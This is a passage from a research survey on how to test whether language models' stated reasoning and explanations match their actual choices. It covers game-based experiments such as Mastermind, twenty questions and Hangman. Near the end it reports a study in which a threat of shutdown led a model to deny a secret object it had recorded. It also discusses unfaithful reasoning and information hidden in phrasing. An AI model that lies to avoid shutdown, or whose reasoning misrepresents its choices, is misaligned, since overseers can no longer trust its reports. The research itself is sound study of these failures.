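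The models scored lower because they did not act on this information. In the matrix games, a player who always chose the best response to the probe's reading would have outscored the model in about 95 per cent of games. This figure is partly a result of the scoring, which used the model's probabilities for both actions and so counted any probability on the worse action as a loss, however small. Scoring only the model's most likely action led to the same conclusion. The size of the loss is more informative than how often it occurred. Llama's own play achieved 34 per cent of the possible improvement from random to optimal play, and acting on the probe's reading would have achieved 96 per cent of the rest.

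The models would also have scored higher if they had acted on their stated beliefs. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, had largely closed this gap in games with two actions, where the best response to its stated belief would have improved its payoff in 8.5 per cent of trials. In games with three actions, the figure was 28.1 per cent.

The reply to the objection relies mainly on these payoffs. Whatever the model used to choose its move, information available at that point would have supported a better one. Sobotka and colleagues add that a Transformer's components begin by applying a linear operation to the activations they read, so they can access information that a linear probe can find. They call the model's failure to use this information a belief–action gap. They also found that the information remained readable in the late layers, where the model forms its action.

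This reply supports the claim that the models played worse than they could have, but it does not show that their stated beliefs were unfaithful. If an accurate estimate had no influence on a move, a faithful account of that move can leave it out. Disagreement between a probe and a report is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it does not measure unfaithfulness.

Another of their findings would allow a more direct test. When the best response was labelled A, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when it was labelled B, the probability was much lower and varied widely. The preference followed the letter even when B came first in the prompt. An experimenter could swap the labels, find the positions where the model's choice follows the letter A, and ask for an explanation. If the explanation cites only the payoffs, it omits the label, which demonstrably affected the choice.

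### Editing the stated reasoning

The main editing tests date from 2023, when *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham, Chen and colleagues, applied four of them to a 175-billion-parameter model answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers cut the model's reasoning short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, paraphrased the text, or replaced it with rows of dots.

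In one algebra problem, researchers changed a correct 24 per cent in the model's reasoning to 20 per cent. The model carried the mistake through to a result of 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent instead of the correct 7.2. The reasoning changed the model's final answer more than 60 per cent of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on easy science questions.

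The dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of writing did not come merely from extra computing time. Paraphrasing made little difference, which is evidence that the model was not hiding useful information in its choice of words. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues describe the larger model's reasoning as less faithful, but that model may simply have needed the text less. They acknowledge that they had no independent knowledge of the model's internal process to check their tests against.

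A Mastermind player's list of remaining candidates is well suited to such edits. Suppose a model is playing the two-digit game, where the response to 12 leaves 23, 24, 31 and 41, and it lists those four codes and then guesses 23. The experimenter can copy the conversation up to the end of the list, edit the list differently in each copy, and ask for the guess again.

| Edit | List in the edited copy | What to expect if the guess depends on the list |
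|---|---|---|
| None | 23, 24, 31, 41 | Usually 23 |
| Cut the list | None | Guesses become less accurate or less consistent |
| Omit the chosen code | 24, 31, 41 | Usually one of these three |
| Leave one code | 41 | 41 |
| Borrow a list from a game in which 12 scored nothing | 33, 34, 43, 44 | One of these four, although the clue rules them all out |

The experimenter also has to delete everything after the list. If the original text continues with "so I will try 23", the model can copy that guess. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this design, corrupting one step and removing all later ones.

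If the guess stays at 23 after an edit, the model may have ignored the list, or it may have detected the error and corrected it. Letting it continue writing can help separate these cases, because a model that writes "these codes don't fit the clue" has evidently processed them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) takes this approach, injecting errors to see whether they constrain the text that follows. If the edit only omits a code, every code still on the list fits the clue, so the model should be less likely to start again.

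The experimenter needs unedited copies to show how often the guess changes by chance. The experimenter should also shuffle the list, in case the model tends to pick the first code, and use a larger board than this one, since a capable model can handle four candidates without a list.

A changed guess also needs careful interpretation. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid to collect a key and unlock a door. They took the prompt from one position and added part of the reasoning the model had written at another position, where it had made a different move. When the model had to move immediately, it gave the move from the added reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had originally made from the position in the prompt.

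Adding a single sentence could have a similar effect. Okcu and colleagues inserted a statement that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that move every time if the probability of its original move had been below 0.7, and 62.5 per cent of the time if it had been at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6 per cent of cases. But telling a model which move is correct is close to giving it an instruction, so the switch doesn't show that the model's own deductions had produced its original move. Editing a candidate list is a fairer test because it changes a premise and leaves the model to choose the move.

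Editing the activations had much less effect. A readout of the activations over the last few words of reasoning predicted fairly well how decided the model was. Yet pushing those activations towards a particular move produced that move only 3.6 per cent of the time, the same rate as pushing them in a random direction. Okcu and colleagues note that other edits might have worked, but the result shows that information a researcher can read from the activations may be hard to use to control the model.

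Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared the two kinds of edit on the same problems. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had to look up a chain of invented names, such as the friend of the neighbour of a given person, and state each intermediate name. For every step, they prepared a false name that led to a known wrong answer. They counted how often the model gave that wrong answer, which is a stricter test than counting any change in its answer.

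Replacing the name in the text produced the predicted answer 88.2 per cent of the time, while replacing only the activations at that name produced it 76.9 per cent of the time. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much answers depend on stated steps, especially in the easiest problems, where the gap was 20 percentage points. But part of the gap may be due to the activation method, since even replacing the activations for the original fact in the prompt produced the predicted answer only 83 per cent of the time.

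Their use of a predicted answer applies directly to Mastermind. If only 41 is left on the list, the predicted guess is 41. That is one of 16 possible guesses, so an unrelated disturbance is unlikely to produce it by accident.

### Making the text necessary

An experimenter can also design the game so that the model has to rely on what it wrote. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) replaces the history of the game with a written summary. After each turn, the model reads its previous summary, its last move and the game's response, and writes a new summary of what it knows. In a separate call, it chooses its next move using only the rules and this summary, so earlier clues can affect the move only through the summary.

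When the model has to choose a guess from the summary without seeing the earlier clues, it can't take the shortcut from clues to move that makes ordinary stated reasoning hard to interpret. If the summary wrongly says that the code contains no 3, the model can't recover the earlier clue that proved it does.

Lidayan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 on five of the tasks that Tajwar and colleagues built, including Wordle, Mastermind and twenty questions. When the models played from summaries instead of the full history, success rates fell by up to 17 per cent for Gemini, 58 per cent for R1 and 50 per cent for V3. Many of the failures came from errors in the summaries, such as a false assumption that a Mastermind code cannot repeat a digit, or a record of a guess the model never made. An error in the summary carried over to later turns until a response contradicted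 it.

These failures show that the summaries mattered, but the design has gaps as a test of faithfulness. In twenty questions, Gemini copied every answer into its summary without stating what it had concluded, so it could work everything out afresh at each turn. In Wordle and Mastermind, the models also wrote further reasoning before each guess, and the summary does not guarantee that this reasoning was faithful. A trained model might also hide information in its phrasing, which an experimenter could check by paraphrasing the summary before the model reads it. Finally, a model that relies on its summary when it has nothing else may ignore the same text when the full history is available.

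Because the secret is known, a program can also grade the summaries. Lidayan and colleagues did this while training Qwen2.5-7B on Combination Lock, a version of Wordle with three-character codes. After each turn, a program computed which digits were still possible at each position, and the model got a reward if its summary matched exactly. The model averaged 9.0 wrong attempts per game when trained with this reward, 10.8 with ungraded summaries, and 9.7 with the full history.

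The grader checks each position separately, which loses some information. In the two-digit game, the clue leaves four codes: 23, 24, 31 and 41. These have a 2, 3 or 4 in the first position and a 1, 3 or 4 in the second, so a summary that lists the possible digits for each position would permit nine codes. The reward also concerns correctness. The move depends on the summary because the history is missing, not because of the grading.

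### Explaining moves made without written reasoning

The opposite design makes the model move without writing anything first. In one set of experiments, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to answer immediately in four tasks, so the models had to compute each answer in a single forward pass (one run through the network's layers). Afterwards, the researchers asked the models to explain their answers and the rules.

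One task was an invented game on a four-by-four board, in which a piece can capture only if it moves from a "hot" square. The models got better at the game, but their explanations did not improve to match. They made up rules, such as that a move depends on whether the square between the two pieces is hot. Chess puzzles gave a similar result. When the researchers instead let the models reason in words while learning the invented game, the models learned to play but still could not state the rules. gpt-oss-20b kept writing in its reasoning that it didn't know them.

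An explanation that happens to be right can also mislead. In another task, the model looked up two numbers in a table and had to combine them using an operation the instructions never mentioned. When the correct operation was addition, the model often described it correctly after training, but it had guessed addition about as often before training. Experimenters who use invented rules should therefore ask for an explanation both before and after training.

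These results are a reason to be cautious about explanations of quick moves, but the training was narrow and may have damaged the models' ability to discuss the tasks at all. After long training on chess, the models tended to answer questions about chess with chess moves. Both models were also small by current standards.

The explanations in Parfenova's chess experiments came from models without such training. Both players can see everything in chess, which makes it harder to tell what an explanation contributes. A reader who recovers a move from the board and the explanation may have found it from the board alone.

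To separate the two sources, Parfenova asked two other models to infer GPT-4.1-mini's moves in 50 of the puzzles under several conditions. The table shows how often their first choice was right. The masked explanations omit explicit mentions of the move, and the random ones come from other puzzles.

| What the model sees | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Masked explanation only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
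| Board and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and random explanation | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Board and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Almost all the useful information was in the explicit mentions of the move. With these removed, the explanation helped readers so little beyond what the board gave them that the difference could be due to chance. The scores were low partly because the readers often failed to name any move that the program could extract. GPT-4.1-mini had done much better at recovering its own moves from masked explanations, but it might have chosen many of the same moves again from the board alone.

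Parfenova also measured how explanations affected the way another model ranked all the legal moves. Given only the board, Qwen2.5-32B ranked the puzzle's solution among its top three moves in 42 per cent of cases. Adding a brief explanation from a different puzzle cut this to 26 per cent. Irrelevant but plausible text can therefore change a move, which complicates every editing test. If an experimenter corrupts a Mastermind deduction and the guess changes, the new words may have caused the change even if the original deduction played no part in the guess. Inserting a deduction from an unrelated game would show how large this effect is.

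The same controls should be more informative in a game with a hidden state. An experimenter could remove every mention of the guess from a Mastermind player's reasoning, then give that reasoning to a second model without the clues. The second model could not work out the candidates itself, so any success beyond chance would have to come from the text.

### Following a belief through the reasoning

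The methods so far mostly compare one text with one move. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) instead follows a model's belief and intended move sentence by sentence. The model, an open reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose to cooperate or defect in each round. Defecting always earns a player more in that round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

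The hidden state was the opponent's strategy, one of five. One opponent always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. A fourth, called tit for tat, copied the model's previous move, and the fifth cooperated until the model defected once, then defected from then on. The researchers ran 50 games against each opponent. They cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence, asked a copy of the model to identify the opponent or choose a move, and recorded the probability of each answer.

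Reasoning usually helped the model identify its opponent's strategy. Against the opponent that always cooperated, it identified the strategy 2 per cent of the time before it began reasoning and 88 per cent at the end. Changes in its belief about the opponent predicted later changes in its intended move better than the reverse. It settled on a belief after 29 to 88 per cent of its reasoning, depending on the opponent's strategy, but typically settled on a move only after 98 per cent.

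This is what we would expect if the model first worked out whom it was playing and then decided what to do. But the order alone doesn't prove that the belief caused the move, and the order was different in the grid experiment. There, Okcu and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b's preferred move typically became stable halfway through the reasoning, and that its preference rarely changed when its reported beliefs did. The grid was fully visible, so the model had much less to infer. The point at which a model decides probably depends on the task, so experimenters should measure it in each new game.

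Against tit for tat, reasoning made play worse. The probability of the best move fell from 0.71 before reasoning to 0.35 afterwards. In 94.6 per cent of the rounds where the model settled on the wrong opponent, it had identified tit for tat earlier.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe the model as retracting correct beliefs and committing too early to false ones. The percentage is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The model named tit for tat in 49 per cent of all its rounds against this opponent before it had written anything, so some of the "correct beliefs" may have been its default answer. The prompt also showed only the last ten rounds, and if both players had defected in all of them, the model could not have distinguished tit for tat from an opponent that always defects. To identify real mistakes, an experimenter would have to compute which of the five strategies fitted the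 visible rounds and count only the cases where those rounds ruled out the model's final answer.

The model could also play well with a false belief. Against the random opponent, it named the right strategy 26 per cent of the time, little better than one in five, but gave the best move an average probability of 0.87. Defecting is the best response to a random opponent, and the model tended to defect whenever it was unsure.

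To find out which sentences mattered, the researchers deleted them one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions for the rest of the text changed. In one round, deleting a sentence about the opponent's consistent cooperation affected the later sentences in which the model identified its strategy. This method finds links within the reasoning, but a sentence the model stated twice may appear unimportant because the other copy remains.

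They also looked for ideas that the model never wrote down, using a technique that estimates which words each layer is likely to produce. In one round against tit for tat, words related to "exploit" appeared in this readout 605 tokens before they appeared in the text. In 74 per cent of rounds across all the games, the "exploit" group was among the top 20 candidates at some point, but the model never wrote any of its words.

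If fear of exploitation influenced the moves, the stated reasoning left out part of their cause. But a word can easily enter the top 20 somewhere in a long text, and Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not test whether suppressing these concepts would make the model cooperate more, though they suggest this as a next step.

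## When the model keeps the secret

When a user asks a chat model to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, the model usually replies that it has one in mind. Any test of its later answers depends on whether this is true. If the model never chose an object, any explanation of why it chose one describes a choice that didn't happen.

Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a dialogue model does not commit to an object as a person would. On their account, every object that fits the answers so far is still a possible secret, and each new answer rules some out. A user can check this in a chat interface that can regenerate replies by giving up, asking for the object, and then regenerating the reply. The model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. This would not happen if it had chosen one at the start and reported it honestly.

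The way models generate text strengthens the argument. Suppose a user tells a model to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) points out that every copy of this conversation contains the same text and therefore puts the model in the same internal state. If the model later names 7 in one copy and 3 in another, the difference arose when it sampled its final answers, not from an earlier choice made in only one copy.

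All the copies might still share one number, fixed by the prompt and the model's weights. Gunnar Zarncke devised an experiment to test for this, described in the forum post *There is no one there*. It sets the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next token, and plays the same game twice with a different first question. A Mistral model's answers implied that its number was above 50 in one game and 50 or below in the other, so no single number fits both. The post reports the same result for Claude Opus 4.6. A commenter notes that commercial models can respond differently to the same prompt even at temperature zero, so an experimenter should run each version of the game many times and compare how often each answer appears.

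### The sum test

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a numerical test. The experimenter tells many copies of a model to think of a whole number from 1 to *n*, then asks some of them "Is it 1?", others "Is it 2?", and so on. Suppose that each copy has fixed a number *X* before it sees the question, and answers honestly. It then says yes to "Is it *i*?" exactly when *X* = *i*, so

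Σ P(yes to *i*) = Σ P(*X* = *i*) = 1,

where both sums run from *i* = 1 to *n*. The numbers do not have to be equally likely. A keeper that picks 7 on 60 per cent of occasions and 3 on the rest still gets 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.

The derivation also assumes that the keeper makes no mistakes. If a keeper with a fixed number gives the wrong answer with probability *ε*, the sum becomes 1 + (*n* − 2)*ε*. With ten numbers, an error rate of 5 per cent raises it to 1.4, so a sum moderately different from 1 does not prove that the keeper had no number.

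Huang and colleagues asked 17 models about each number from 1 to 10, with 200 trials per number.

| Sum of "yes" probabilities | Models |
|---|---|
| 0 | GPT-4o (May and November 2024), GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, DeepSeek-V3 |
| 0.005 to 0.045 | QwQ-32B, o4-mini, Llama 3.3 70B |
| 0.205 | o3-mini |
| 0.465 | Llama 3.1 70B |
| 0.640 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 0.980 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| 1.085 | GPT-4o (August 2024) |
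| 1.195 | Llama 3.1 405B |

The remaining model is o1-mini, for which the paper prints −0.005. This must be a misprint, since probabilities cannot be negative.

Most of the models denied almost every number. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were estimating how likely the user's guess was to be right. With ten numbers, any one guess is probably wrong, so the most plausible reply is no. A model that had chosen a number but denied it when asked would also score zero, so the test assumes that the model answers honestly.

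The models that did say yes favoured 7. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 60.5 per cent of trials, to 6 in 20 per cent and to 8 in 12.5 per cent. People who pick a number also favour 7, so this bias is compatible with a fixed choice.

A sum near 1 doesn't prove that the model chose a number and kept to it. With ten possible numbers, a model that has chosen none but says yes to each question one time in ten also gets a sum of 1. A model that kept to one number and answered honestly would get 1 however many numbers were possible. The August 2024 GPT-4o got 1.085 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with three, 2.025 with nine and 0.08 with twenty.

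The spread of the model's answers also suggests that it had not chosen a number. In the protocol, the model's acknowledgement is a fixed sentence ("Got it! I've thought of an integer…"), so every copy reaches the question in the same state. Shkolnikov argues that the copies therefore cannot have chosen different numbers. If they had all chosen the same number, they would have said yes to it nearly every time and almost never to the others.

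A better test would include questions about more than single numbers. A commenter on *There is no one there* suggests checking whether a single distribution over numbers explains the answers across all branches. GPT-4o's answers imply that it should say yes to "Is it greater than 5?" about nine times in ten. If it said yes only half the time, no fixed choice could explain both results.

Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models do no better at keeping a number in mind. However, their test used a set acknowledgement, so o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 could not choose a number in hidden reasoning before the question arrived. The test shows what these models do without a record of the number, but gives little evidence of what they would do if they could make one.

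### Contradictions are a poor substitute

A model can play well without having chosen a secret if its answers never contradict one another. In Huang and colleagues' Yes-No Game, GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. A program tracked which of 60 objects still fitted all the answers and stopped the game when none did.

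A player with an object in mind only has to check each question against it, while a player without one has to make each answer fit all the earlier ones, which gets harder as the game goes on. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5 per cent of its games.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o more help. In one version, the prompt included their rankings of the objects by volume, length, weight, density and hardness. In another, they told the model its object at every question.

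| Help given to GPT-4o | Games with no contradiction | Mean questions before a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 75 |
| Rankings | 3.0% | 55 |
| Its object | 21.0% | 68 |
| Rankings and its object | 27.5% | 88 |

Huang and colleagues take these results to confirm that the main difficulty is keeping a hidden object fixed. The last row is hard to reconcile with that, because GPT-4o had its object and the rankings in its context and still contradicted itself in 72.5 per cent of games. If every wrong answer led to a contradiction, one wrong answer in 200 would produce roughly this failure rate over 250 questions. The printed rankings also place each object under only one attribute, so a model whose object was a cat could look up its weight but had to estimate its hardness. Many of the contradictions in the original game may therefore have been ordinary mistakes that a keeper with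 a real secret would also make.

*Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, has a better-controlled task in which the model keeps the secret. The model must choose a word from a list of 80 to 100 and answer according to the attributes listed for each word, even where these conflict with common sense. A program asks up to 20 questions. Some are traps whose answers are already settled, such as whether the word has an attribute that every remaining word shares. The model loses only if it contradicts itself. Gemini 2.0 Pro succeeded in 95.5 per cent of games, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 91.2 per cent and Flash-Lite in 82.5 per cent.

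These scores measure consistency, which is what Badola and colleagues set out to test. They are not evidence that the models had chosen a word. A keeper can win every game without choosing one, by checking which words still fit its earlier answers and giving any answer that leaves at least one possible.

Huang and colleagues also adapted a magic trick that requires the player to track numbers mentally. The user asks the model to think of four numbers and repeat them, so that A, B, C, D becomes ABCDABCD. If the model moves the first number to the end, the list becomes BCDABCDA. Moving the first three into the middle then leaves an A at each end. The model sets the first A aside. The remaining moves and deletions always eliminate everything except the last A, so the remaining number must equal the one set aside.

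The model passes if it names the same number for both. Eleven models answering without written reasoning passed between 0 and 26 per cent of 150 trials, and only two exceeded 6 per cent. Reasoning models did much better, with pass rates from 36 per cent for o4-mini to 100 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

Even a perfect score does not show that the model had four numbers when it said it did. All the instructions are still in the conversation at the end, so a reasoning model can choose its numbers then and work through every step at once. Huang and colleagues accept that the written reasoning serves as a scratchpad. A model that favours one number can also pass by luck, and about two-thirds of the correct answers from o1-mini and o4-mini involved 7.

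### Asking for the secret during the game

A more direct approach is to ask the keeper for its secret during the game. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. Their keeper secretly chose a target from a numbered list of ten numbers or ten objects, and another model asked it yes-or-no questions. After every turn, the researchers forked the keeper and asked the copy for the target's position on the list. The drift rate is the number of times the reported target changed, divided by the number of turns.

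A model also judged whether the keeper's public answers contradicted one another. The table gives the drift rate and the share of games with a contradiction, both in per cent.

| Keeper | Numbers: drift | Numbers: contradictions | Objects: drift | Objects: contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Seed-1.6 | 17 | 43 | 11 | 0 |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29 | 0 | 11 | 5 |
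| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38 | 81 | 38 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54 | 29 | 27 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71 | 0 | 33 | 2 |

GPT-4o's reported target changed at least once in every game, yet the judge found no contradictions in its answers. This is possible because the reports are never part of the main conversation. Suppose the list includes 18 and 60, and a copy names 18 after the first question. If the keeper then says its number is above 50, the next copy can name 60. Anyone reading the main conversation sees only answers that fit 60.

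The differences between models are less certain. Each keeper played only about 20 number games and 40 object games, judging by the percentages, and many of these games shared their opening turns.

Luo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-14B to report a more stable target, by penalizing differences between its later probabilities and those it gave when first asked. Its drift rate in the number game fell from 37 to 14 per cent, but its public answers still contradicted one another in every game. A stable report is therefore not enough to show that the keeper is using a secret to choose its answers.

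Luo and colleagues describe the reported probabilities as the model's internal belief state. Shkolnikov objects that the question may create the answer, because it adds text to the conversation and so changes the model's state before it replies. A different reply therefore need not mean that the model changed an earlier choice, since it may not have made one.

To test this, Shkolnikov ran a similar game with two open models from 2026, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When the prompt only told them to choose secretly from ten options, their later reports were spread across the options and changed from one question to the next. In another version, the prompt added "Your secret choice for this game is index 8," and the models gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability, while drift fell to almost zero. When Shkolnikov let a model state its pick openly and kept the pick in the conversation,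 the model's later reports matched it about 99 per cent of the time.

The models could evidently keep a secret once it was written in the text. The experiment was narrow, since every game used the same ten numbers and the same assigned secret. A program also wrote the keeper's yes-or-no answers, so the experiment tested whether a model could recall its secret, not whether it could answer questions about it correctly. Still, the results support Shkolnikov's reading of drift. Luo and colleagues measured a real instability in a model's stated belief, since its answer to "What did you choose?" changes as the conversation grows, but they did not show that the model had made a choice and then abandoned it.

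The same experiment shows why explanations from such a model are unreliable. When a model named an option in reply to a question and then explained why it had chosen it, the explanation fit whichever option it had just named. When the prompt supplied both the secret and a reason for it, the models gave that reason. An explanation of an unrecorded choice may therefore sound convincing even though there was no earlier choice to describe.

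In principle, a researcher could look for a choice in the model's activations instead of asking the model about it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) takes a related approach. It finds the point within a single reply at which a model's probabilities settle on its eventual answer, before that answer appears in the text. In *Hidden Commitment* (2026), a Qwen model had to answer from one of two conflicting documents. A probe could tell almost perfectly which document the model was using as it formed its answer, but did much worse at the end of the prompt. If guessing games work in the same way, a probe applied just after "I have thought of a number" would find little sign of a chosen number. Neither paper tests this, since both follow a choice within one reply rather than a secret held over several turns.

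### Hangman with and without private notes

Baldelli and colleagues give a proof that a keeper whose replies depend only on the public conversation cannot reliably keep a secret. Suppose a game of Hangman has reached the pattern _ _ _ N E T, which fits both "planet" and "magnet", and the user guesses L. The correct reply is yes for "planet" and no for "magnet". But the public conversation is the same in both cases, so the keeper's probability of saying yes is also the same. It therefore cannot reply correctly every time in both cases.

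The proof assumes that either word could have been the secret. It doesn't apply to a model that always chooses "planet", because the weights would supply the same word every turn. Like Shkolnikov's argument, the proof rules out only a secret that differs between games with identical transcripts. The exception may matter in practice, because models choose some words much more often than others. When Baldelli and colleagues asked for the secret word, gpt-oss-120b most often answered "planet", and gpt-oss-20b most often answered "python".

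The experiment directly tests whether the model has a fixed secret. After four turns, the game is split into several copies. In one copy, the model has to reveal the secret. In each of the others, it answers whether the secret is a particular word. The five candidate words, including the revealed one, all fit the game so far. The model passes if it says yes to the revealed word and no to the other four. In a second task, the Diagnosis Simulator, the secret is a medical condition and the user asks about symptoms.

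The researchers compared keepers that saw only the public conversation with two kinds that had a private record. One kind kept all its hidden reasoning from earlier turns, and the other kept short notes that a separate call to the model rewrote after each reply. The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each keeper passed.

| Keeper | Hangman: public text only | Hangman: reasoning kept | Hangman: notes | Diagnosis: public text only | Diagnosis: reasoning kept | Diagnosis: notes |
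|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 94 | 76 | 2 | 66 | 70 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12 | 82 | 98 | 26 | 54 | 96 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 92 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 100 | 14 | 82 | 56 |

Success in Hangman depended almost entirely on whether the model had a private record. Four existing memory systems that store and retrieve past conversation passed no more than 14 per cent of games, because they saved the rules and the guessed letters but not the secret word, which the model had never written in public.

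The keepers without a record failed in different ways. In the diagnosis task, gpt-oss-20b usually denied every candidate, including the one another copy had just revealed. This resembles the sum test, where some models denied every number. In Hangman, gpt-oss-120b often said yes to several words.

Even with notes, Qwen3 32B rarely passed the diagnosis task. Without notes, it often named its condition in public, which counts as a failure even if its answers are consistent. How the model keeps its notes also matters. When Qwen3 32B had to decide when to rewrite them, its Hangman score was 12 per cent instead of 92.

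Commercial chat products had the same problem in November 2025, when Baldelli and colleagues tried playing Hangman with Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT with GPT-5.1. All three claimed to have a word and answered a question about the letter A. When the researchers asked them to be completely honest, all three replied that no word was written down.

Gemini's published summary of its reasoning shows that its secret word changed between turns. On the first turn it chose "GALAXY". On the next, when the user asked about the letter A, it reasoned that the word was "JUNGLE" and answered no. An experimenter who had seen only the first turn's reasoning would have recorded that answer as a lie. But the model had no access to its earlier choice, and the answer was correct for the word it was then using.

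None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. A newer model's ability to keep an unrecorded secret will depend partly on whether its interface carries hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, so an experimenter should check this before running the forking test.

### Recording the secret

The simplest remedy is to assign the model a secret. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026), the keeper's instructions for twenty questions include the line "Your secret entity is:", followed by the object.

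If the model must choose the secret itself, the experimenter can ask for the choice in a separate call, log it, and include it in the keeper's prompt for the rest of the game. Private notes also work, but the program should save every version, because a model that can rewrite its notes can also change its secret. Keeping all the hidden reasoning is less practical, because it took about ten times as much text as the notes in Baldelli and colleagues' experiments, and companies may show outsiders only a summary of it, as Google did with Gemini 3.

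People who play these games for fun have found another solution. *The Stateless AI Guessing Game* recommends having the model write its object into the conversation in a code or a foreign language that the player won't read. Shanahan and colleagues mentioned an encoded record as a possible fix in 2023. The method works for casual play but is a poor choice for an experiment, because the guesser may decode the record if it is also a language model, and the keeper may encode the object incorrectly.

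Gemini proposed printing a hash of the word, a string of characters computed from it. The user could then check at the end that the word had not changed. The hash would not help the model remember the word, because the only feasible way to recover the word from a hash is to try out candidate words.

Once the secret is recorded, the experimenter can check the keeper's answers and private reasoning against it. Asking a few copies of the model for the secret before play begins is a useful check that the model has read it. Models will still make mistakes, as GPT-4o's contradictions in the Yes-No Game show, and may deny a recorded secret for other reasons, such as a threat.

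Once the secret is written down, the experiment no longer tests whether a model can hold a choice in mind without a record. Huang and colleagues regard written records as a way around models' difficulty with this, not a cure. This is a serious loss for research on silent memory but a small one for tests of stated reasoning, because experimenters can't compare the reasoning with an unrecorded choice. Assigning the secret also means the model no longer chooses it, so experimenters who want to study how models explain their choices should let the model choose and keep the log.

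## Separating deception from error and from playing the game

A log can show that a player's statement is false without showing why the player made it. There are four possible causes.

| Cause | Example | What the speaker had in its prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake about the world | A villager accuses another villager of being a werewolf | Its own role and the discussion |
| A lost or absent secret | A keeper denies that its object is an owl, then names the owl when the user gives up | No object |
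| A lie that the rules invite | A werewolf claims to be a villager | Its role, and rules that allow false claims |
| A lie that the rules do not invite | A keeper in twenty questions denies its recorded object to avoid losing | The object, and rules that call for true answers |

To separate deception from error and from playing the game, an experimenter needs a record of what the speaker knew when it made a false statement. The record shows whether the speaker had enough information to know the statement was false. If it did, the rules show whether lying was part of normal play.

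Shanahan and colleagues suggest regenerating the statement many times, a test that needs no record. The answers will vary widely if the model is making something up, and will repeat the same error if it has learned something false. A model playing a deceptive character may also repeat itself, but its story should change with its audience. For example, a dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. The test is weak within a single game because the audience stays the same, so it can't distinguish a consistent lie from a consistent mistake.

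*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) sets aside intent and looks for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. It accepts three kinds of evidence for this belief. The conversation may contain clear evidence of the truth, the model may give the true answer once the experimenter removes a pressure to lie, or its training may have required it to learn the fact. Games can easily supply the first kind, because a program can put the secret in the prompt.

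### Denying a recorded object

*Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a threat would make a model lie about a secret it had written down. The model is the keeper in a short game of twenty questions. It chooses an object from a list of three to five, such as apple, banana, orange and pear. On every turn it must write three fields: its selected object, its reasoning, and a yes-or-no answer.

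Marioriyad and colleagues first use a script to ask about the object's properties. The questions about fruit include whether people can eat it, which is true of all four, so every object remains possible. They then fork the conversation and ask about a different one of the four objects in each copy, with questions such as "Is your selected object the apple?" A keeper that has one fixed object and answers honestly will say yes in exactly one copy. They count the game as deceptive if the keeper answers no in every copy.

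The researchers compared three versions of the prompt. One contained only the rules. Another included a statement that the model loses if the game ends with a yes to one of these questions. The last included a warning that if the model lost, it would be "immediately terminated and shut down". They set the sampling temperature to zero and repeated each game with every possible ordering of the list, for a total of 300 games per model and prompt. The table shows how often the models denied every object.

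| Model | Rules only | Definition of losing | Shutdown threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 1.28% | 26.72% |
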